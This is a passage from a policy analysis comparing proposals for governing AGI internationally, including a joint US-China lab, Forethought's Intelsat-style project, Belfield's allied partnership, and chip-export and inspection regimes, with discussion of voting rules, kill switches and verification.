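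The plan failed partly because the two sides could not agree on who should take the first risk. The United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union, which had none, would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN. Even a different sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

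In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority's proposals in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its first atomic bomb the next year. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a more recent proposal inspired mainly by the Baruch Plan, describes the plan as having nearly achieved its goal. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the vote count makes it look closer to success than it was.

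Miotti's timetable for AI is closer to Gromyko's order than to Baruch's. A leading country would cap its own companies first and then invite others to sign a treaty, so it would risk its lead before knowing whether anyone would follow. The veto would be less of an obstacle to MAGIC's export controls, which members could impose without the Security Council. Forethought considers a US-led project more feasible than a UN-led one and less likely to stall in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

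### A joint US-China laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose trying to end the AI race without a ban. They think AI disarmament is hopeless because countries would have to give up too much. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, whereas one that gives up frontier AI loses new medicines and enormous wealth. But cooperation is easier with AI than with missiles because a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country can immediately bring its rival to the same level.

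A promise to share would not be credible alone, because a government could secretly keep its best model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the United States and China create a joint laboratory so good that neither country has a better model to hide. It would merge a top laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would channel their AI investments into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the computing power used to run finished models (inference) roughly equally, because otherwise one might be able to run thousands of times as many copies as the other.

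This arrangement would weaken the motive for a secret rival project. A government that has the world's best model has less to fear from its rival, and a small secret project would struggle to beat the laboratory. A laboratory with 180 units of computing, for example, would probably improve faster than a secret project with 10. Each time the laboratory releases a better model, both countries receive it and the secret project loses any lead it had.

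A country would still have a motive to run a secret national project. The project could start from the laboratory's latest model and employ people who knew its methods, so it would only need to find the next improvement. As AI does more of AI research, even a lead of a few months might grow into a large one. Goldstein and Salib welcome the spread of ideas among the laboratory's researchers because both countries would benefit, but only one country would benefit from ideas that reached a secret national project.

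Splitting the inference computing equally would make cheating easier, because many of the chips that run models can also train them. Each government would control a large stock of chips, and the proposal includes no inspections to detect their diversion to training and no penalty for it. The United States would also have to give up about 43% of its inference computing if the two countries divided their existing stock equally, assuming it is distributed like the AI computing power in Epoch AI's figures. China could build more instead, but American export controls have long limited its access to the best chips.

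The joint laboratory might also fall behind without any cheating. Goldstein and Salib propose merging two laboratories and leaving the rest free to compete. American companies spend so much that one outside the merger could overtake the joint laboratory. China would then have good reason to resume racing. To reassure China, Washington would have to restrain American companies, as MAGIC would require.

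### Many states with a hand on the switch

Another design, multi-sovereign deterrence, would give member states their own means of stopping a violator. An international organisation would gather most of the computing used for frontier AI in a few monitored sites, develop models there and let members run them for approved purposes. The design builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage such projects.

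The organisation would scale penalties to the seriousness of the violation. For a minor violation, a member would lose access to the most advanced models. For a more serious one, it would lose access to all advanced models, and for the most serious, its access to computing in general would be reduced. Harsher penalties would need the support of more members. Members would also hold remote switches that could disable AI chips, and about 30% of members acting together could use them. In an extreme case, a single state could attack a data centre with conventional weapons. The data centres would be far from cities to limit casualties.

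With ten members and a 30% threshold, any three could shut down a dangerous project. A violator would need the support of seven other members to prevent this, whereas in the Security Council one permanent member's veto is enough. But three allies could also shut down a rival's project when the rival had done nothing wrong. The proposal allows for a threshold above 50%, which would make such abuse harder, but if six votes were required, a violator would need the support of only four other members to avoid a shutdown.

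The switches would work only on chips that contained them, and a state that made its own chips could leave them out. The other members would then have to rely on the threat of attack. The United States and China are among the states most able to build a secret rival, and both have nuclear weapons. A threat to attack either one would be hard to believe and extremely dangerous to carry out. The free-rider problem would also return, because an attacker would face the retaliation alone.

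## What would a US-led AGI project ask of allies and outsiders?

Rival powers would have to agree to a worldwide monopoly on AGI before it could begin. Two other designs would start with the United States and its allies, which control most of the chip supply chain, and then set terms for everyone else. The research group Forethought published the more detailed design, "Intelsat for AGI", in January 2026. It is named after the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The other design, from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme.

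Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding states. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to leave open the chance of China joining. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

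The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to states in good standing, meaning those that follow the minimum rules. Other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

### What each kind of state gets

| | What it receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Profits in proportion to its investment, influence over decisions, the right to buy frontier chips, and all the benefits of good standing | Contribute money, goods or services; obtain approval and accept oversight for any training run above 10^27 FLOP; keep the organisation's other agreements |
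| Outsider in good standing | A share of the profits, the right to buy API access to some models, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources | Show that it has not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission; refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members |
| Outsider not in good standing | None of these benefits, and no AI-related trade | |

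The compute threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A million H100 chips would need about 29 days to reach it, so inspectors would look for some of the world's largest data centres rather than clusters of a thousand chips. The organisation could change the threshold as algorithms improved. In Forethought's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is less strict and would let a member exceed the threshold with permission, provided overseers could verify that the new model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

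For most outsiders, the free equity would matter less than the trade. Half of the 10% goes to countries in equal shares and half according to population. If 150 countries with a combined six billion people qualified, a country of 60 million would own about 0.083% of the project. If the project paid out $1 trillion in profits in a year, that country would receive about $830 million, or $14 a person. Losing access to AGI and everything made with it could cost the country far more.

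### Refraining is easier than enforcing

The main penalty, exclusion from AI-related trade, works only if nearly every possible supplier takes part, but an outsider can keep its good standing without helping to punish anyone. Members might agree to take part under the "other agreements", which the draft leaves undefined. For outsiders, Forethought only suggests, among its reasons for the United States to join, that the project might get non-members to promise not to supply chips to states without good standing, potentially including China and Russia. Under the draft, an outsider would not lose its good standing for breaking such a promise.

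In the ten-state example, states enforced a rule because only enforcers received a benefit worth 4 units. Under this draft, an outsider could buy access to the project's models, sell AI products to an excluded country, and keep the profits from both. If enough states did so, the excluded country would lose little.

The conditions for good standing are also hard to apply. A state must "verifiably" have stayed below the threshold, but the draft creates no inspectorate. Cyber espionage is so common that a strict reading of the rule against cyberattacks would disqualify many states, and a looser reading would let the voters choose which ones to disqualify. Read literally, the draft also gives a state that has tried a forbidden training run no way to regain good standing. Forethought wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to steal model weights or race. A state with no hope of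 readmission would no longer have that incentive, and it would also have lost the promise that protected its sovereignty.

### Could the others rule against the United States?

The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for decisions about an outsider's standing and about enforcing the organisation's agreements. A case against a member would presumably count as enforcement. Votes are based on equity, but companies and individuals that own shares cannot vote, so the outcome of a vote depends on who buys the 23% of shares.

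| Assumption | US | US and other founders | Everyone except the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| States buy the whole 23%, and every share votes | 52% | 67% | 48% |
| Companies hold the 23% and cannot vote | 67.5% | 87% | 32.5% |
| Companies hold the 23%, and the 10% for states in good standing carries no votes either | 77.6% | 100% | 22.4% |
| Companies hold the 23%, but the US keeps exactly 52% of the votes | 52% | 80.8% | 48% |

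If every share is voted, the founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. The average founder other than the United States holds almost 2%, so without one ally's votes, the other founders could need support from non-founders.

If companies hold the 23%, the United States has 52 of the 77 voting shares, just over two-thirds, and can decide alone that another state has lost its standing. The same would be true before any of those shares were sold, if unsold shares do not vote. The United States would lose this two-thirds majority once other states had bought more than one percentage point of the equity. Its majority would be much more secure if the 10% carried no votes. The draft suggests this is the case, since it lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members receive and outsiders do not. Forethought's summary gives the United States 52% of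 the votes. If that is a fixed voting share and not just a reference to its equity, the United States would always need some support from others to reach two-thirds.

Under every assumption in the table, the other members hold at most 48% of the votes, so they cannot rule against the United States. The draft could avoid this by barring an accused state from voting on its own case. Then 32 of the other members' 48 points would be enough to rule against the United States.

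One further rule would restrain the United States when it alone has two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary says that major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits this. Under this rule, the Five Eyes countries would be one founder short, and the four chip states could block a decision by voting together but still could not pass a ruling against the United States. Forethought defends the US majority as a concession needed to get the United States to take part at all, since it expects American dominance under most of the alternatives.

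### Kill switches and a divided key

Since the other founders could not outvote the United States, Forethought proposes two physical safeguards in case the US defects, for example by seizing the project's data centres once AGI exists. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split the means of unlocking them so that six of the nine founders would have to agree.

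Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same proposal with fuller notes, suggests Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7, and each person gets one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the 7. A person with one point could draw lines through it to any number on the axis, so one point does not reveal the key. A threshold of six requires a more complicated curve, which takes six points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a special arithmetic, so that five shares reveal nothing about the key.

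Under the divided key, unlike the voting rules, the United States counts as one founder among nine. It could not unlock a stored model without five partners, and six of the other founders could unlock their copy without it. But a model in use has to be unlocked, at least inside the chips that run it. A government that seized a working data centre might copy the weights from there, depending on how well the hardware protected them. The United States could also train a replacement, because the companies that built the original would probably be American, and their staff would know how to do it again using the computing power still in the country.

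The switches have similar weaknesses. American forces could cut a data centre's outside connections before taking it over, so that a signal from The Hague or Tokyo would not arrive. The other founders would also have to notice the seizure and act before anyone moved the weights. Using the switches would destroy very expensive equipment they had helped pay for, so each founder might wait for another to go first. Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. If so, a founder such as New Zealand could threaten to shut down the project to win concessions.

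Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse such switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If each founder's chips were in its own country, the other founders could halve the project's computing power by destroying theirs, but the United States would still have the remaining chips.

Forethought's reasons for Washington to accept any of this include shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets to American AI. Forethought admits that many of these threats are very unlikely today, but argues that governments might behave differently if they believed AGI was close. Its author has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. *Open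 Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a less demanding alternative, in which companies with shareholders from many countries would develop AGI. It argues that this would be more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI arrives soon.

### How the real Intelsat reduced American control

The United States has shared control of a strategic technology before, which is the best evidence that it might do so again. In the early 1960s it could have built a satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose an international system mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent AT&T from building a private monopoly that would serve only rich countries. Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to work with other countries. Two years later the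 United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim treaty. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

Members owned the satellites and voted in proportion to what they paid. The British edition of the treaty, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States a quota of 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought puts the US share at 60.1%. New members could take no more than 17% in total, which kept the United States above half. Comsat managed the system and cast the American vote.

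However, 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed at least one European partner. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain contracts, budgets or launches, the additional points required fell to 8.5, which those three allies could supply. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

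The interim treaty protected the United States from expulsion, much as Forethought's draft would. The governing committee could treat a member as having withdrawn if it was six months late with a payment, but this needed 73.5 votes, and all the other members together had 39. A member's rights were suspended automatically after three months, however, so the United States could not have voted that down. Forethought's draft has no such automatic penalty.

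American dominance of Intelsat was meant to be temporary. In return for favourable interim terms, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in 1973. It capped any one governor's vote at 40%, and Comsat lost management of the system by 1979. The board could approve a substantive decision with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of all but three governors, regardless of their share of the vote. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to block a decision.

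The permanent treaty also separated running the business from judging members. The most serious penalty was to declare that a member had withdrawn, which an Assembly could do if two-thirds of those voting found that the member had failed in any obligation. Each state had one vote on this regardless of how much it had invested, and the voting rule gave the United States no special protection.

The treaty was much weaker against rival systems. A member that wanted its own international satellites had to consult the Assembly about whether they would cause Intelsat significant economic harm, but the Assembly could only make recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt. Competition grew from regional satellite systems in the 1980s and from fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The US share of ownership later fell to 18%. The US Congress' *Communications Satellite Competition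 and Privatization Act of 1998* (1998), a bill with a House committee's report, sought to privatise Intelsat fully and open the market. Privatisation followed in 2001.

Unlike Intelsat, a project that relies on a monopoly for safety could not tolerate competitors. A national security exemption would leave an even larger gap in that monopoly, because a military training run could be as dangerous as a civilian one.

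It may also be harder to repeat a deal in which the United States accepts less influence later in return for more at the start. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States cared most about early choices, such as which type of satellite to use, so it lost little by giving up later influence. With AGI, its lead might grow. The United States now needs its partners more than it did in 1964, because of their place in the chip supply chain. But it might need them much less by the time Forethought's draft requires a permanent agreement, which is within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

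### Belfield's F-35 for AI

Belfield proposes a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership, in which the United States, its democratic allies and Western technology companies would jointly pay for the largest training runs. The allies would have no formal votes. Belfield considers CERN a poor model because its research has little military use. A joint laboratory with China would be "neither feasible nor desirable", Belfield argues, because the risk of espionage would be too high.

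Lockheed Martin leads work on the F-35, with subcontractors in several countries. Allied governments take part in three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, how freely their firms can bid for work and how early they get access. The programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The United States removed Turkey from it in 2019, which is a warning to junior partners.

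Belfield considers giving every member a veto, giving each one vote, or weighting votes by contribution, but thinks these all risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. More probably, the United States would make decisions itself after notifying or consulting the others. The computing clusters would be on American soil, protected by American security agencies. The allies' power would come from their ability to leave and to withhold money, talent, chips or chipmaking machines. Doing so would slow the next generation of AI but would not disable clusters already running. The allies could also threaten to build a rival project, though Belfield doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing the American protection they depend on.

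The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster and train a frontier model, with thorough risk assessments and tests.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they pay for a larger cluster and a new model, and repeat this every year or two.
4. They bring in the remaining private and national projects. Instead of a ban, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and eventually perhaps only, to the partnership.
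5. They negotiate monitoring agreements with adversaries such as China.

An ally would have to pay its share, meet very strict security standards and perhaps join an agreement on chip exports. In return, its people could use the models through an API. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer access locally. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to inspected power stations. However, a copied model would keep working without new shipments, unlike a reactor, which uses up its fuel.

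The plan has no clause on breach or expulsion, but the repeated investment in the third phase could discourage members from breaking the agreement. A state that stopped paying could be left out of the next model and have only the old one. The United States would face no such routine check. It would have the first and greatest access, and the allies would have only their bargaining power to hold it to the terms. It can also act quickly, as it did in June 2026 with the order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models.

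Adversaries would get no models and no advanced chips. The partnership might give them information, such as the dates of large training runs and edited results of its risk assessments, and might later admit inspectors. Belfield argues that this would calm them, and that they would have less reason to fear a surprise attack because an American president would struggle to prepare one secretly with so many partners involved. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that outsiders would find a consortium of governments harder to restrain by threats than a single country, because it would have more hard power and could control the whole chip supply chain. China could therefore worry less about a sudden attack but more about permanent weakness.

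The two plans offer China very different terms. Under Forethought's plan, China could buy equity, or stay outside and keep its benefits by obeying the training limit. Belfield's plan would keep China under export controls without promising to lift them in return for restraint, so the partnership would give China no access that it could later withdraw.

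## Which proposals trade chips for inspection?

Any state that wants to stay at the frontier of AI has to keep buying chips, and firms in a handful of countries make nearly all the best ones. Several proposals would use this dependence to secure inspections, letting states buy advanced chips only if they admit inspectors. None of these proposals needs a joint laboratory. Companies could keep building models, and the consortium's power would come from control over their hardware.

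### One country's path through Belfield's system

Belfield proposes two institutions to support the US-led partnership, which could include many more states than the partnership itself. An International AI Agency would write safety standards for frontier AI, check that states and companies followed them, and help members gain skills and computing power. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet those standards. The agency corresponds to the IAEA, and the agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

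A country that makes no chips and wants 100,000 of the best ones for a new data centre would first have to regulate its own companies. A developer planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP would notify the government beforehand, and might later have to submit a written case that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do. The developer would also report how it protected its model weights and share the results of its safety tests. The agency would compare the country's rules with the common standards and check whether companies had done what they promised.

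Once the agency had certified the country's regulations, the country could order the chips. Each chip would have a unique number, and a registry would record its owners from manufacture to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it, so every seller would have a reason to check its buyers.

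Auditors could do some checks remotely. A server can send a chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so moving a chip 7,000 km further from the server would add about 70 milliseconds to the round trip, far more than the few microseconds Belfield mentions. A smuggler cannot make a reply arrive faster than light allows, so a distant chip cannot easily pass for a near one. Auditors can use similar puzzles to check whether a chip is busy without learning what it is computing.

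Inspectors would also visit data centres to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips. They could inspect only randomly chosen racks, which would expose fewer trade secrets. Random checks are good at catching large-scale cheating. If the country had secretly moved 2% of its 100,000 chips elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 200 chips picked at random from the registry would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. They could easily overlook a much smaller diversion, but even 2,000 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. These checks would not find chips that were never in the registry, such as those a state had made itself.

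Suppose inspectors find 20,000 chips missing and the government refuses to account for them. Under Belfield's plan, only countries whose regulations the agency has certified may import advanced chips, so the agency would judge the case. The exporting states would have to act on its finding against a customer, and perhaps an ally. A negative finding would stop further large sales, but the 80,000 chips still in the data centre would keep working. Belfield suggests that future chips might need a regularly renewed digital certificate, so that an issuer abroad could slow or stop them. A government would need to trust the issuer a great deal to buy a data centre on those terms.

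The cut-off need not be permanent, since the participating states could reassess the country if it came back into compliance. Belfield sets no deadline for this reassessment and doesn't list the evidence a country would need, so a government that had corrected its behaviour could still wait years for an exporter to agree.

### Why withhold chips?

Belfield's first reason is that few firms can supply AI chips. Many steps in their production have only one to three manufacturers. By comparison, each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59. The most important firms in AI chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run the agreement. They could also leave most of the electronics trade alone, since the most advanced AI chips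 make up only about one in 400,000 chips, according to an estimate by Belfield and several co-authors.

The second reason is that chips become outdated quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems had been doubling every nine months. If that pace continued, a state that matched the leader when its chip supply was cut off would have a sixteenth of the leader's computing power three years later.

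But a country cut off from new chips could get much closer to any fixed level of danger even as it fell much further behind its rivals. Better methods reduce the computing needed to train a given model, so if the country could learn those methods, its old chips could train models that they previously couldn't. The threat of a cut-off could therefore influence a government that wants to compete in AI, but might not stop one that only needs a model good enough to design a weapon.

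### Chips for Peace

Access to chips is the main reward in Belfield's agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a wider exchange in which members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise get little, and cooperating to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states willing to accept all three commitments could join.

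The safety rules would cover only models whose capabilities could threaten global security. Governments would find the likely developers of these models by monitoring the companies that use the most computing power. A central organisation would issue common standards, but each member would put them into its own law, because O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly.

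The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would also review one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Peer reviews cost less than a large inspectorate, but two friendly governments might go easy on each other. O'Keefe expects powerful members such as the United States to add their own intelligence work, law enforcement and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software. The essay doesn't give a voting rule for expulsion.

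Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would have to obey the rules themselves and impose controls on others. They would coordinate their chip exports and might extend the controls to cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. Belfield's agreement restricts chip exports and would have governments report large cloud computing jobs, but it doesn't expressly stop a compliant country from renting its chips to one that has been cut off. O'Keefe's cloud computing controls could prevent this. O'Keefe's proposal would also have procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone.

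Benefit-sharing would compensate states for these burdens. O'Keefe suggests cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power to run them, training and cash. Recipients would help decide which benefits were worthwhile, partly because many poorer countries think the IAEA's assistance has fallen short of its promises.

### A recipient that leaves with the chips

The same benefits could destroy the agreement. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might defect and "still walk away with shared assets", such as computing hardware and model weights.

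Suppose richer members give a country 10,000 H100s so its hospitals and schools can run AI models domestically. Chips that run models can usually train them too. At 40% of full speed, these chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about nine and a half months, so a programme meant to reward restraint would have given the country the means to break the rules.

Sharing model weights would be even riskier. A recipient would not need to train its own model. It could remove the safety restrictions with a little retraining, or sell copies to a state outside the agreement. Expelling a member would not recover the weights, so a government that intended to cheat would wait until it had received the most valuable model.

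Members could reduce this risk by offering access over a network or computing in a data centre abroad, since they could switch off either one. They could also hand over chips in small batches, so that a country always had another delivery to lose. Small batches would help less with model weights, since a defector might need only one copy of a sufficiently dangerous model.

However, the benefits that are safest to give also leave the recipient most dependent on the givers. After Washington quickly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a country might want chips on its own soil, where nobody else could switch them off. O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen the recipient but remain safe for the givers if it defects, and thinks the whole plan may depend on finding them. The essay's most relevant tool is hardware that blocks certain risky uses, but O'Keefe calls this speculative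 and doesn't know how well it would resist a determined government.

Chips for Peace also works best if private companies develop most frontier AI and their governments regulate them honestly. A government might regulate a national champion too leniently, or build a dangerous system for its own armed forces. Other members could then expel it, but if it was a major chip supplier, they would also lose access to its products.

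### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would assess governments instead of data centres, certifying that each country enforced common standards on its AI developers. It is modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Belfield places this approach at one end of a spectrum and the International AI Agency, which would check particular firms and computing clusters, at the other.

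If a country had no certificate, certified states would ban imports of its goods made with AI and could also refuse to sell it specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate.

This rule corrects a weakness in Forethought's plan, which lets an outsider stay in good standing while supplying a country that has lost its own. Certification would make each state's trade depend on whether it helps punish violators. It would also put pressure on a country that makes its own chips, because that country could ignore a chip embargo but would still want to sell its goods abroad.

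The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell whether AI helped to design a washing machine, and a strict ban could cover most of a country's exports because so many companies now use AI. Importing states might accept the harm to their own economies to punish a small country, but withdrawing certification from the United States or China would start a trade war, so the organisation would be under great pressure to overlook either country's failure to comply. A ban limited to AI models and services would be easier to enforce but a weaker deterrent. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its armed forces built something dangerous.

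### Chips under a halt treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let members keep the right to make, buy and use AI chips under inspection. An agency called ISIA would monitor chip production and how data centres used the chips. Members could sell chips and chipmaking equipment only to one another. The treaty would stop the development of new frontier models, so it would not offer members any.

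Non-members could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, while the agency monitored for forbidden training. If that proved too generous, members could ban these rentals and cut off API access to models. A country outside the treaty could then lose chips, cloud computing and AI services.

The draft treaty would presume approval for sales of chips between members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. AI chips last only a few years, whereas a country that bought the equipment might build up a chip industry, withdraw from the treaty and keep producing chips long afterwards. This distinction partly answers O'Keefe's warning about defectors. By the same reasoning, members can fairly freely share things that wear out but should be careful with things that last, especially model weights, which never wear out.

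A country that made or held chips outside the treaty could face a "protective response" from other states. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that governments must be willing to destroy an unmonitored data centre by force if nothing else works. Governments would carry out the response, so each would in effect have to decide whether the evidence justified it. No permanent member of the Security Council could block action in advance, but a government could attack by mistake or use a supposed violation as an excuse.

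The draft's numerical limits are best guesses, and its drafters accept that governments might prefer to start with smaller steps that would make a later halt possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar halt that would preserve access to current, safe applications of AI. The United States and China would jointly lead the coalition.

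A less drastic treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let development continue above a compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable, but each national government would have to enforce the order on its own companies.

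### Who has to enforce the rules?

| Design | Who inspects | Who judges a state | What members must impose on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | The agency, alongside national regulators | The agency, by certifying each country's regulations; the participating states can reassess a country that returns to compliance | No large exports of advanced chips to non-compliant states |
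| Chips for Peace | The central organisation's experts and other members | Not specified; the penalty is expulsion | Controls on chip exports, perhaps also on cloud computing and weights |
| Certification of countries | The certifying organisation | The same organisation | Bans on imports made with AI, and possibly on chip exports |
| Halt treaty | ISIA | In effect, each government that considers responding | No sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members |

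All four designs would require members to act against outsiders or violators. The cost of export controls would fall mainly on chokepoint states such as Taiwan, which might also face retaliation from China. The import bans are the only measure in the table that would spread the cost of punishing a violator across nearly every member. That is fairer, but it also gives nearly every member a reason to vote against punishment.

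### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Belfield answers the older objection that AI is software by pointing to the size of the largest training runs. If past trends continued, the largest run of 2030 would use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce, and inspectors could hardly miss it. Belfield concedes that this argument would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread a training run over many small sites.

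The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that chips resemble enriched uranium, in that few countries have enough of either, but points out that civil and military AI are not sharply distinct in the way that civil and military nuclear programmes are. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, and a bomb normally needs about 90%, so an inspector can learn something about a government's intentions by measuring how enriched its uranium is. An inspector who counts chips can establish how much training a data centre could do, but not whether the resulting model will be used for civil or military purposes.

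A state could also follow every rule during training and misuse the model afterwards. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the example of a government that tells an advanced system to develop new biological weapons. Chip inspections would do little to prevent that. They are better suited to enforcing limits on who trains the largest models and under what precautions.

Restraint might be easier with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* argues that a superintelligence nobody could control would kill its owner too, whereas a bomb gives its owner an advantage over its enemies. A government that believed this would have little to gain from cheating. But governments disagree about the danger, and one that thought it could control the system would still expect to gain enormously from building it.

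The parties could disagree over inspection itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the two countries' positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed only in the number of on-site inspections each year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would accept three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and both continued testing underground. An AI agreement might likewise shrink to cover only what satellites and sales records could reveal.

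*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests that a single international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a system that verified many national projects, though states might lose some sovereignty. It concludes that it is too soon to tell which would be more feasible. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends working on definitions and inspection techniques now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Belfield expects slow progress. The IAEA took about thirteen years to produce its model agreement for full inspections.

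### Smuggling

An embargo gives its targets a reason to smuggle chips, find training methods that need fewer of them, and build their own factories. Belfield replied in 2024 that existing export controls already created these incentives, and that most assessments found little smuggling. That reply is weaker now, because the think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all as fast as an H100 and were gathered in one place, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

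These figures also support Belfield's registry, since nobody was tracking each chip. Chips that report their location would make smuggling even harder, but they would do nothing about the untracked chips that smugglers had already delivered. The agreement would therefore be weakest in its first years, when a cheating country would have the largest stock of these older chips.

### Two classes of states

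The Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused resentment by letting five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to the rest. Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement could do the same, particularly in countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but might not yet have suitable regulations.

The chip agreement's formal terms are fairer than the nuclear treaty's, because any country can import chips once it meets the standards. But countries that make chips would have much less reason to fear penalties than importers would. If inspectors found that the United States had broken the rules, Taiwan would have to stop manufacturing for American companies while relying on American protection, and it would be reluctant to do so. An importer that broke the rules could not count on the same reluctance. O'Keefe's procedures for restraining powerful members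 could reduce this inequality, but only if those members agreed to be bound by them.

### An agreement without China

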